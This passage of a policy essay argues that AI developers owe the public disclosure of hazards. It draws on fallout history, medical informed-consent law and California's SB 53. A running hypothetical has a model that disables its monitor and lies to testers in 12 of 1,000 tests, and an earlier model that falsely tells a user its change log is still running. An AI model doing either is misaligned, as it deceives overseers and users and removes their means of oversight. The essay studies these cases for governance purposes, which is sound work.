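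In December 1958 the committee began its best-known project, collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium. It falls with the rain, passes from grass to cows to milk, and ends up in children's bones and teeth. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet for the public, explains that the teeth children were shedding therefore held an irreplaceable record of what they had absorbed. Schools, libraries and scout groups helped to collect about 320,000 teeth, and each child got a badge that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". A chemist at Washington University made the measurements.

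In late 1961 Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published results in *Science*. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951 averaged 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The average for those born in the second half of 1954 was 0.588, more than three times as high. Later work found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950. These figures measured exposure, not illness. The organisers had wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years, but never did.

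The survey's effect is harder to establish. In August 1963 the US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Nation's *Barry Commoner, the People's Biologist* calls the survey's evidence the treaty's "scientific underpinning", and Alvarez and Mangano give it a key role, though Mangano directs the organisation that now owns the teeth. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* says more cautiously that President Kennedy was already seeking a ban but that the uproar over children influenced him. Reiss's husband, also a doctor, presented the findings to the Senate that August, after the negotiations had ended, so his testimony could have helped to get the treaty ratified but not to get it written. Kennedy's science adviser had discussed the results with him, so they may also have had an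 earlier effect that is hard to measure.

Commoner credited the voters. He recalled that parents had flooded the Senate with letters, and that the senators were convinced by how well informed these parents were, since they could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. Commoner was not a neutral witness, and the survey was less neutral than his ideal of informing people and leaving the decision to them. Alvarez and Mangano say the survey deliberately combined research with a campaign to end the arms race.

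The survey also had an advantage that critics of AI developers lack. The AEC could classify its own data, but the survey drew its evidence from children's teeth that parents mailed to St. Louis, which the AEC had no power to classify. If a model switches off a monitor inside a company's test environment, people outside the company have no evidence of it that they can collect themselves.

### Voters who ignore or misread the facts

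Ubell cited surveys in which at least a third of Americans had never heard of fallout, and estimated that only about 12% understood it even at a basic level. Newspapers did not always make the risk clearer. When the AEC published an estimate of the harm from radioactive carbon, the toll was small in one Pittsburgh headline and 172 children killed a year in another.

Wording also affects people's choices. Dahl describes an experiment in which people choose between two programmes to fight a flu that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first, but most choose the second when researchers present the same options in different words.

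This is a problem for guardians too, because sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. It is also a reason to let more than one party describe the evidence. If only the developer describes the test results, everyone may hear that the model behaved well in 98.8% of tasks but not that it deceived its testers 12 times.

Public ignorance is a poor argument for secrecy if the secrecy helps to cause that ignorance. A right to information also doesn't depend on everyone using it. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* argues that elections can check governments only if citizens at least have a right to the information, and treats how they use it as a separate question. The farmer may never read about the 12 incidents, but his union, his newspaper or the candidate he votes for might.

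Still, Bruno warns that disclosure alone often fails to deliver what its supporters promise, and recommends adding ways for opponents to challenge unjustified secrecy. In St. Louis, facts reached voters because scientists gave talks and volunteers handed out forms in schools.

### Secrecy that a democracy has chosen

Citizens may also decide they are better off not knowing something. A town can vote for unmarked police cars without asking for a list of their number plates. In *Democratic Secrecy*, Dennis Thompson (1999) accepts that some policies would fail if everyone knew the details, but argues that such secrecy is justified only if people have decided in public to allow it.

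By this standard, a legislature could let developers withhold transcripts that would teach people how to defeat a monitor, if it debated the rule openly and could repeal it. A developer cannot give itself that permission. The lack of a law requiring it to publish the 12 incidents does not mean that the people's representatives have allowed it to keep quiet. A legislature has not decided a question it has never considered, and voters who do not suspect that models switch off monitors cannot have agreed to let companies hide it.

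Bruno adds that democratic values themselves permit some secrecy, for example to protect deliberation and dissent. This would cover the discussion in which the developer's staff made their estimates. If every remark became public, an engineer who thought the risk was 2% might say 0.5% instead. The company could publish the range of estimates without saying who gave which figure.

### Other countries and private companies

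Fallout from nuclear tests crossed borders, and a catastrophe caused by AI could too. The physicist Stanley Livingston, who appeared with Ubell, objected that Americans were exposing people all over the world who had no say in the tests. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly argues that no single country can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because people elsewhere would also suffer from their use.

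This is a strong objection to calling a national vote the whole world's decision, but it gives developers no reason to keep quiet. A teacher in Kenya has no vote in California, but if a Californian company publishes the 12 incidents instead of telling only American officials, she can learn about them and press her own government to act, perhaps by negotiating a treaty like the test ban.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a more direct remedy. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from the technology. Online discussions would follow, then citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate together, and finally a global assembly. Landemore admits that the first stage might be unrepresentative, and it would miss the farmer. It would also be of limited use without disclosure, because people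 can hardly say what AI should never be allowed to do if the company asking them is hiding what its AI already does.

A developer may object that the AEC owed the American people an account of what it did because it acted in their name and with their money, whereas a private company spends its own money. Bruno thinks duties of transparency bind private actors too, but this cannot mean that every business has to disclose everything it knows. A baker can keep her recipe secret because the public has no decision to make about it, but the developer's evidence bears on whether the law should let the company go on imposing a danger on everyone.

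When legislators do not suspect that a hazard exists, a company that knows about it has to volunteer at least enough for people to see that there is something to decide. The company could say that the proper democratic procedure is for a legislature to demand the evidence, and that it owes nothing until then. This would be reasonable if legislators knew what to ask for, but here the company's silence keeps them from raising the question at all.

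### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some campaigners want to make public support a condition of developing superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the institute has since listed more than 134,000 signatures.

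The two conditions give scientists and the public separate roles. Scientists would judge whether the technology was safe, but even if they all agreed that it was, public support would still be required. Both groups would need evidence from developers. The Statement does not specify how to measure support or how much people must know before it counts. If the bookkeeper told a pollster that she was in favour, and then learned that existing models had disabled the systems monitoring them and lied about it, her earlier answer would be a weak mandate.

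The same caution applies to opposition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a US poll that the institute released with the Statement. Of those polled, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His conclusion goes beyond the figures, since someone can want regulation and also want their country to develop superintelligence first. But the poll suggests that developers cannot assume the public agrees to what they are doing.

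### Early, public and open to challenge

A dispute over nuclear reactors in the 1970s illustrates the kind of disclosure citizens need. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core again within about a minute, or the core may melt. In late 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission tested such a system on a small model in Idaho, and steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. By then, electricity companies were investing tens of billions of dollars in reactors.

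*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* recounts how a few members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, heard about the tests from another citizens' group. In July 1971 they published a report that ordinary people could understand, and two national television networks covered it that evening. They then examined the AEC's new safety criteria, which assumed that the core would keep its shape in an accident. The AEC's own experiments had shown fuel rods swelling and buckling at temperatures the criteria allowed. One critic later admitted that he had started out unsure of the basic differences between the two main reactor types. At public hearings in 1972, the critics were surprised to find that many people inside the nuclear programme shared their doubts.

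The critics could challenge the AEC because they had its test results as well as its conclusions, and because the licensing rules let members of the public demand a hearing. The results would have been more useful if the tests had come before the investment. A developer should similarly disclose hazards while people can still change its plans, because they can vote much less freely on a model once millions of businesses depend on it than before its release.

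In the example case, the developer should publish the count of 12, a description of the tests, the staff's range of estimates and the planned release date, well before the release. A confidential report to the regulator might satisfy a duty to rescue. It does not satisfy a duty based on democratic decision, unless a legislature has openly chosen that arrangement, because the regulator would be deciding on the public's behalf and nobody else could judge its decisions. The evaluator needs the transcripts and the freedom to say publicly if the company has misread them.

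A farmer and a bookkeeper have the same claim to what an AI developer knows about a model's risks, because each has one vote. Even if they can't repair the model or escape the danger, they can ask their representatives why the law allows the release, or decide that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is worth taking. If the developer announces that the risk is "acceptable", it should say how large it thinks the risk is and what benefits it weighed against it, so that they can dispute the risk estimate or the claimed benefits.

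The developer would have a reason to publish even if it deleted the model. Deleting it would protect the farmer from that model, but he and other citizens would still have to decide how to regulate the next one. The fact that an ordinary training process produced a model that behaved this way matters to that decision.

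## How much must be disclosed, and by whose standard

A developer that accepts a duty to tell people about its model's hazards still has to decide how much to tell them. It cannot describe every test, and a vague warning would not be informative enough. Doctors have the same problem with the risks of operations, and courts have spent decades deciding which ones surgeons should disclose to patients. Depending on the court, the standard is what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know.

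### Three standards from medicine

Under a professional standard, a doctor must disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclose. In *Sidaway v Bethlem Royal Hospital and the Maudesley Hospital Health Authority* (1985), Mrs Sidaway was left partly paralysed after an operation on her neck damaged her spinal cord. Her surgeon had probably warned her that the operation might damage a nerve root, but not that there was a risk of less than 1% to her spinal cord. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against her because a responsible body of neurosurgeons would also not have mentioned that risk. Lord Bridge, one of the judges, allowed an exception for dangers so large and grave that no prudent doctor would fail to mention them, such as a 10% chance of a stroke.

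Under a reasonable-person standard, a doctor must disclose material information. In the leading American case, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding whether to have the treatment. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist with back pain, was paralysed from the waist down a day after an operation on his spine. His surgeon testified that paralysis could follow about 1% of such operations, and that he did not tell patients this because many would then refuse surgery. The court ordered a new trial, in which a jury would decide whether a 1% risk was enough to require a warning.

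The D.C. Circuit objected to relying on custom because it doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure and feared that courts would mistake the lack of one for a custom of silence. It also thought that patients' right to decide called for a standard that doctors could not set for themselves.

The third standard is what this particular person would want to know. Lord Scarman, who disagreed with the other judges in *Sidaway* about the law, thought this was the right test "as a matter of ethics" but too subjective for a court to apply. The D.C. Circuit rejected it because doctors would have to guess what each patient cared about.

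A patient's questions can show a doctor which risks matter to her. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since she was nine. Before an operation on that eye, she questioned her surgeon "incessantly" about complications and asked whether something could cover her good eye to protect it. He never mentioned sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that can spread to the other eye after about 1 in 14,000 such operations. She developed it and lost the sight in her good eye. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that this risk was material. Under its test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

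In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court replaced the professional standard with essentially the same test. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall, and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. When this happens, the baby has about a 1 in 500 chance of a nerve injury to the arm, and the court put the risk of cerebral palsy or death at less than 1 in 1,000. Montgomery's doctor did not mention these risks because she thought most women would then ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. Montgomery's son was born with cerebral palsy.

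The doctor's reason for keeping quiet was strong evidence against her, because patients who would choose differently after hearing about a risk find that risk significant. The same reasoning applies to a developer that withholds the 12 incidents because it expects customers to leave.

Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, reports that US states are still split almost in half between professional and patient-centred standards. The two standards may be converging, because doctors now learn to think about disclosure from the patient's side.

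UK law also kept a professional test for deciding which treatments a doctor must discuss. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not told a patient that he could take anti-inflammatory drugs. She thought them inappropriate because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis, and responsible doctors agreed with her. He died of a cardiac arrest, but the UK Supreme Court held that she had not been negligent. The court gave the example of a doctor who rules out six of ten possible treatments, with the support of responsible colleagues. The doctor must discuss the remaining four and their material risks, but need not mention the six.

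### Industry practice, the reasonable citizen and the user

Under a professional standard, a frontier developer would owe what responsible frontier developers customarily disclose, which it could learn from its competitors' reports. But frontier developers, unlike surgeons, are few, so each would set much of the custom meant to bind it. The test in *Sidaway* also protects a doctor who follows one responsible body of opinion even if other doctors disagree. Two or three respected companies that kept bad test results private might therefore make it acceptable for every developer to do so.

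Hall describes a stricter version, in which courts consider what other doctors would regard as acceptable and not just what they do. This would help if most engineers disapproved of their own companies' secrecy, but an engineer's training does not teach her how much danger a farmer would want to hear about. The High Court of Australia made a similar point about doctors. It reasoned that the patient has to choose using information that only the doctor has, so it would be illogical to judge what the patient needs from the doctor's perspective alone.

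The reasonable-person standard is harder to apply to the farmer than to a patient deciding whether to have an operation, because we have to specify which of the farmer's decisions the information should be material to. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe might be irrelevant to his 25-year loan but very relevant to how he votes, since his vote concerns everyone's safety.

A company with millions of users can't find out what each of them cares about, but it can answer their questions. If the bookkeeper asks whether the model has ever interfered with software that records its actions, the company knows that this matters to her and should tell her the truth, even if most users would not care. But it should not wait for her to ask. The D.C. Circuit observed that few patients could identify the right questions without first getting an explanation, and hardly any bookkeepers would think to ask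 about this kind of interference.

Under *McCulloch*, engineers could decide which technical alternatives are worth mentioning. If there are ten known ways to stop a model from switching off its monitor and six of them don't work, nobody outside the field needs to hear about those six. But if delaying the release by six months would work, a developer that rules it out because of the cost is making a commercial judgement, and *McCulloch* would not justify leaving that option out.

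### What makes a risk material

| Risk the doctor did not mention | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia (Montgomery) | 9–10% | The doctor should have disclosed it |
| Paralysis (Canterbury) | About 1% | A jury had to decide |
| Spinal cord damage (Sidaway) | Under 1% | The surgeon was not negligent |
| Inflammation that can blind the good eye (Whitaker) | About 1 in 14,000, or 0.007% | The surgeon should have disclosed it |
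| Aplastic anaemia, a blood disorder (an earlier US case) | 1 in 800,000, or about 0.0001% | The doctor was not liable |

No single percentage determines which risks doctors must disclose. The D.C. Circuit cites one case in which a doctor had to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss and another in which a doctor was not liable for failing to disclose a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court held that a risk's materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the treatment's benefits matter to her, and what the alternatives are.

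A calculation shows why these other factors matter. Suppose the bookkeeper saves $2,000 a year by using the model, and a serious failure would cost her $200,000 in lost clients. If she cares only about the money, she should stop using it once the yearly chance of such a failure is above 1%. Now suppose another company offers a model without this danger that would save her $1,990 a year. Switching would cost her only $10 a year, so a 0.005% chance of failure, which is smaller than the risk Whitaker faced, would be reason enough to switch. Montgomery was in a similar position, because a planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for her baby.

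A fact can be material even if it would not change a decision by itself. If the bookkeeper learned of two separate faults, each with a 0.6% chance of causing the failure, neither alone would make her stop, but both together would. For this reason, the D.C. Circuit rejected a rule that doctors need to mention only decisive risks. Similarly, since the risks from successive AI releases add up, a developer should not leave out a 0.1% chance of catastrophe just because it is small.

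If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the farmer has a 0.1% to 2% chance of dying, which is 14 to 280 times Whitaker's risk of the inflammation. A developer would find it very hard to argue that a reasonable person would attach no significance to this. If the catastrophe would instead kill a million people, his chance of dying is between 1 in 8 million and 1 in 400,000. That is comparable to the risk of aplastic anaemia in the table, so a developer could plausibly argue that the danger to him is immaterial by medical standards.

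But medical standards are designed for patients making decisions about their own bodies. Häggström calculates what a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean for the whole population:

8,000,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

For each person, this is about a seventieth of Whitaker's risk, and many people would ignore it when making their own plans. A legislator deciding whether to allow the release could hardly ignore 8,000 expected deaths. But that figure is an average, based on a one-in-a-million chance that everyone would die and otherwise nobody would. Philosophers disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large losses. Häggström would give the calculation serious weight but would not prohibit a release on that basis alone. Disclosure requires less certainty than prohibition, because legislators who accept such calculations need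 the figure and the rest can ignore it.

### When the probabilities are disputed

Whitaker's 1 in 14,000 figure was the rate at which the inflammation followed such operations, but nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones. Even in *Sidaway*, some surgeons who gave evidence were reluctant to express the risks as percentages, and Lord Bridge thought this understandable.

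We can sometimes decide whether a risk is material even when its probability is disputed. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, a reasonable person would want to know about the risk whether its probability was 0.1% or 2%. A company can therefore publish the range of estimates while its staff still disagree about the right figure.

The dispute matters more if some estimates are low enough to make the risk immaterial. Suppose the developer's chief scientist puts the chance at one in a billion and concludes there is nothing to disclose, while several respected outsiders put it at 1%. If the company may use its own estimate, it can avoid the duty by choosing an optimist to make it. Under the professional standard, a doctor may keep quiet if one responsible body of opinion supports silence. For catastrophic risks, we could reverse this rule and require disclosure if one responsible body of opinion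 considers the risk material. Häggström goes further and argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model.

Under the reversed rule, the public might receive a long list of remote risks, because some expert will be alarmed by almost anything. The word "responsible" would exclude opinions with no evidence or argument behind them. Guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, offers a sensible way to shorten the rest of the list. Doctors must mention a serious possible outcome even if it is very unlikely, but need to mention less serious complications only if they are frequent. A developer could similarly leave out a rare formatting error but include a model's rare attempt to deceive its testers.

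Staff at the company disagree about the estimates, but nobody there disputes the count of 12. The count is material if it would reasonably affect someone's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The staff's disagreement is material too. If surgeons' estimates of a patient's risk of paralysis ranged from 0.1% to 2%, she would want to know that they disagreed, and an average of their figures would hide it.

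### Cotra's case for evidence transparency

Most patients told that an operation carries a 1% risk do not ask to see the data. They can rely on the figure because many surgeons have done the operation and researchers have studied the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is far less mature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may only mean that the model learned to do well on that benchmark. Companies' claims about safety are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove.

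Many people want outside evaluators to audit these claims, but Cotra thinks it is more urgent to produce much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies are managing it. Outside investigators should then practise "evidence transparency", publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

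Cotra expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from each other. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they learn mainly from published reports, which often leave out what an engineer would need to copy a safety method.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would be harmed by a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff do from faster development, so they would probably trade speed for safety differently.
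- Other experts could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, it is very hard to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

The third benefit matters especially when experts disagree. Suppose one evaluator calls the developer's new model safe enough to release and another calls it dangerous. Outsiders who have only the verdicts can do little except choose whom to trust. With the transcripts, they might discover that the two evaluators counted different things as incidents.

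Cotra accepts that the evidence will never be completely open. Companies want to protect trade secrets, evaluators have limited time, and some details would be dangerous to publish. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that a careful reader of METR's report can interpret the findings roughly as well as Cotra can. This is a demanding standard of openness, and a report that gave only the evaluator's overall rating would not meet it.

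### A plain statement and evidence to check it

Evidence transparency conflicts with a point in *Montgomery*, where the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she cannot reasonably be expected to grasp. A thousand transcripts would bombard the farmer in the same way, but the evaluator could do very little with a paragraph written for the farmer.

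We therefore need two standards. To help lay people make decisions, a developer should state in plain language whatever a reasonable person would find significant, and answer users' questions. To let experts check its conclusions, it should provide enough evidence for a competent outsider to test them and possibly reach different ones. A developer can meet either standard and fail the other. If it posts all 1,000 transcripts without explanation, experts can check its work, but the bookkeeper won't know whether to move her clients' accounts. She would understand a single clear, reassuring page, but nobody could tell whether it was true without the evidence behind it.

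Courts already divide the work in a similar way. The D.C. Circuit thought that experts should normally identify the risks of an operation, but that jurors could judge for themselves whether a risk would matter to a patient. Hall notes that even states with a patient-centred standard usually require expert testimony on how large the risks are. This works because a patient's lawyer can call a surgeon from another hospital. If only the defendant's colleagues had ever seen the operation, jurors would have much less reason to believe the 1% figure.

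The developer should meet the expert standard and also give the plain statement. Scientists and journalists will often explain the evidence to everyone else, but that may take them months, and the bookkeeper has tax returns to file this week. The developer already knows what it found and can say so in a paragraph. A reasonable person who never looks at the evidence would still want to know whether anyone independent had checked the statement. The developer should therefore include this in the statement, and it can truthfully report an independent check only if it has given someone the evidence.

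The grounds for disclosure support the two standards to different degrees. Respect for persons mainly supports the plain statement, because people need to understand a danger to plan their lives around it. Informed consent also supports the plain statement, and it gives extra weight to the bookkeeper's own questions because her permission has to rest on what matters to her. Rescue and the duty not to harm mainly support giving evidence to experts, who can use the transcripts to find the fault and reduce the danger. The complaint about who chooses the questions also supports expert access, including the freedom to run new tests. Trusteeship supports both, because a beneficiary is entitled to a clear account and someone must be able to inspect the records behind it.

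Democratic decision also supports both, and it gives the farmer a complaint that respect alone might not. Suppose the developer publishes an honest statement that the farmer understands, but lets nobody outside the company see the transcripts. The statement gives him what he needs to think about his loan and his daughter's future. But as a voter, he can object that critics cannot challenge the company's account before he has to decide whether to believe it.

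## Regulators, users or the public: who is owed disclosure

The farmer wants independent experts to see the transcripts, although he will never read them. A developer can therefore owe him a disclosure that it makes to someone else. The claimant is whoever the developer would wrong by keeping quiet, and the recipient is whoever gets the information. They are often the same person, as when a surgeon tells a patient about the risks of an operation.

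Suppose a water company finds lead in a town's supply and reports it to the public health inspector, who lives in another town. The company owes this information to the residents, because they drink the water. Whether telling the inspector is enough depends on what the residents need the information for. It may be enough if she can shut off the supply before anyone drinks from it. But a father who has to decide tonight whether to make up a baby's bottle with tap water needs to hear about the lead himself.

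The difference also determines who can release the company from its duty. Ben can release Ana from her promise to return his book, but his sister cannot, even if she is the one who collects it. Likewise, an official cannot waive the farmer's claim to a test result by telling the developer it need not publish, unless citizens have openly given her office that power. If the inspector ignores the water company's letter, she wrongs the residents, but the company still has a duty to them and must warn them itself once it learns that she has done nothing.

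### Claimants and recipients on each ground

| Ground | Claimant | What the developer must tell | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | People in danger, though on Miller's view strangers at a distance may have no claim | Whatever would help to reduce the danger | Anyone who can reduce it | As soon as a warning could help |
| Creation of the danger | Everyone the model endangers | Hazards it has not removed, and what it has not tested | People who can protect themselves or help to control the model | Before exposing anyone, and for as long as the danger lasts |
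| Respect | People whose plans the danger could affect | A plain statement of the danger | The same people | While they can still change their plans |
| Consent | Each person who would bear a serious risk | Material information, and honest answers to questions | The same people | Before exposing them, which must wait until they agree |
| Trusteeship | Users who entrust something to the developer, and anyone it has promised to serve | Hazards, and its own conflicts of interest | The beneficiaries and whoever can act for them | Before they ask |
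| Epistemic rights | People with a claim to know, such as those whose safety is at stake | Test results, and how it chose and counted them | The claimants and independent researchers | When it has results, and when outsiders raise new questions |
| Self-government | Citizens | What they need to decide whether to allow the risk | The public | Well before release, and even if it deletes the model |

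Several of these grounds make a regulator a suitable recipient of disclosure, but none of them makes it the party to whom disclosure is owed. Its staff have claims only as people who live with the risk, like the farmer. A law can give the regulator a right to a report, but that right exists to protect other people.

Only some grounds for disclosure allow the developer to tell someone else in place of the person affected. An evaluator can find a fault on the farmer's behalf, but cannot consent for him or decide whether he should take out a 25-year loan. The grounds also set different deadlines. A rescuer would call the regulator on the day the staff found the 12 incidents, whereas citizens could wait a few weeks for a careful public statement, as long as it came well before the release.

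### What current laws send to whom

California's SB 53 divides information between the public and the state. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

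The state's Office of Emergency Services receives other information in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Journalists and citizens cannot get these reports through California's public records law. From 2027 the office will report each year on the incidents to the legislature and the governor, but only in combined form and without names.

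The two channels divide roughly at a model's release, which suits the bookkeeper better than the farmer. She can read the public report before deciding whether to use a new model, and the law requires the company to give people a way to contact it, though not to answer their questions. The farmer learns only in general terms how the company handles models it uses internally, although one of those could endanger him as much as a released model. Citizens may also learn of the risks too late to influence the decision to release the model, because the company may publish its report at the moment of release.

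New York's RAISE Act has a similar division. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the act requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, as well as frameworks that cover such use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to report how they have used a model and expect to use it, including in developing or overseeing other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal deployment a company must disclose or make public.

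Illinois's SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with it. The audit's value to the farmer depends on who receives the findings. If the auditor reports only to the company's board, the farmer will know that someone has checked, but not what they found.

### The example case under SB 53

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. These are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments had narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Nobody was harmed in the example case, so only the fourth kind could apply. It has four conditions:

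1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
4. The way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The 12 incidents probably meet the first condition, since the model lied to the testers. They arguably meet the second, because a successful lie would keep the monitor switched off. But they probably fail the third, because the staff designed the tests to elicit misbehaviour. A lawyer could argue that the staff designed them to elicit misbehaviour in general, not this behaviour in particular, but the company would still have a good defence for not reporting. It could also dispute the fourth condition, because its staff's estimates vary so widely.

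If the model had done the same thing once while repairing code on the company's own network, the incident would have met the third condition. The company would then have had 15 days to report it, unless the company judged that the incident did not show a materially increased risk.

There is a sensible reason to exclude tests from reporting, since otherwise the most careful companies would file the most reports and might test less. A fire brigade does not need to hear about every smoke alarm test, but it would want to know if a popular alarm had failed 12 tests in 1,000. The example case is more like the failed alarm.

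The definition also excludes the bookkeeper's case, because the earlier model deceived a user rather than its developer when it closed the log of its changes and told her the log was still running. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state, but hers would count as critical only if it had caused serious harm.

Other parts of the law might still cover the 12 incidents. If the company uses the new model internally and assesses the catastrophic risk, it must send the state a summary. If it releases the model, it must publish one. It must not make a materially misleading statement about that risk, but a summary could mention "rare interference with monitoring in adversarial tests" without giving the number of incidents.

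### Telling the regulator first

There is a good case for telling a regulator before anyone else. A specialist office can read technical evidence that would mean little to a layperson. If it receives reports from five developers, it may notice that all their models disable monitoring, a pattern no single company could see. It can also keep reports confidential, so developers can include details that would be dangerous to publish, and engineers may write more frankly. California's legislature exempted such reports from the public records law on the grounds that they could contain information that might threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident.

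The strength of the case for disclosing to a regulator depends on the regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it may need to build expertise in AI. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports but gives it no power to stop a release. A rescuer has to tell someone who can act, so an office that can only read a report and pass it on is a weaker choice than one that can delay the release.

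A more general problem is regulatory capture, in which an office that is supposed to control an industry starts to serve it instead. This can happen without bribery. Officials may depend on companies for data, hope to work for them later, or spend so much time with their staff that they come to share their views. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a built-in conflict of interest because it measured the fallout from weapons it had developed. If only officials receive a company's report, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials treated the company too gently.

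Each regulator also serves only one country or state, while a catastrophe could affect every country. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The government of the teacher in Kenya may therefore never hear of the danger. Sending confidential reports to more regulators would help, but would leave out people in countries that have no such regulator.

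These objections apply to telling only the regulator. The developer could send the regulator the transcripts on the day it finds the incidents and publish a plain statement a few weeks later. If the regulator wanted a longer delay, it should have to set a publication date and give a reason, such as a fault that someone could exploit until the developer fixed it.

### Tiered disclosure of internal use

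Charnock and colleagues propose tiered disclosure for models that companies use internally. The public would receive a general report, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive a more detailed one in confidence. The proposal covers any model that does privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models. This includes released models that the company also uses for such work. That makes sense, because releasing a model doesn't reduce the risk that it will tamper with its successor's training.

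The full list of disclosures covers the models' capabilities, their uses, the safety measures and the rules for staff. Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what does it plan to do if it sees them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures does it use?
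- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Each piece of information would belong to a tier based on the harm its disclosure could do. A company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without revealing a weakness, but the details of a particular monitor could help someone evade it. Information can also move between tiers. For example, a company could tell regulators which family of models an internal model belongs to, then tell the public after a short delay. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but on its own it could leave a sudden jump in capability unreported for almost three months.

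Two parts of the proposal are harder to justify to the claimants. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could agree to keep a review confidential if it might embarrass the company, because companies would then be more open with them. The greater access may justify this, but embarrassment to the company does not weaken the farmer's claim to know. They also accept that, until the risks of disclosure are clearer, companies will decide what goes in each tier, which would give control to the party with the most to hide. It would be better to treat information as public unless the company can give a specific reason to restrict it. SB 53 does something like this for redactions in published documents, but not for the reports it keeps confidential from the start.

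### What embedded evaluators can publish

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. METR did this at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 and found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

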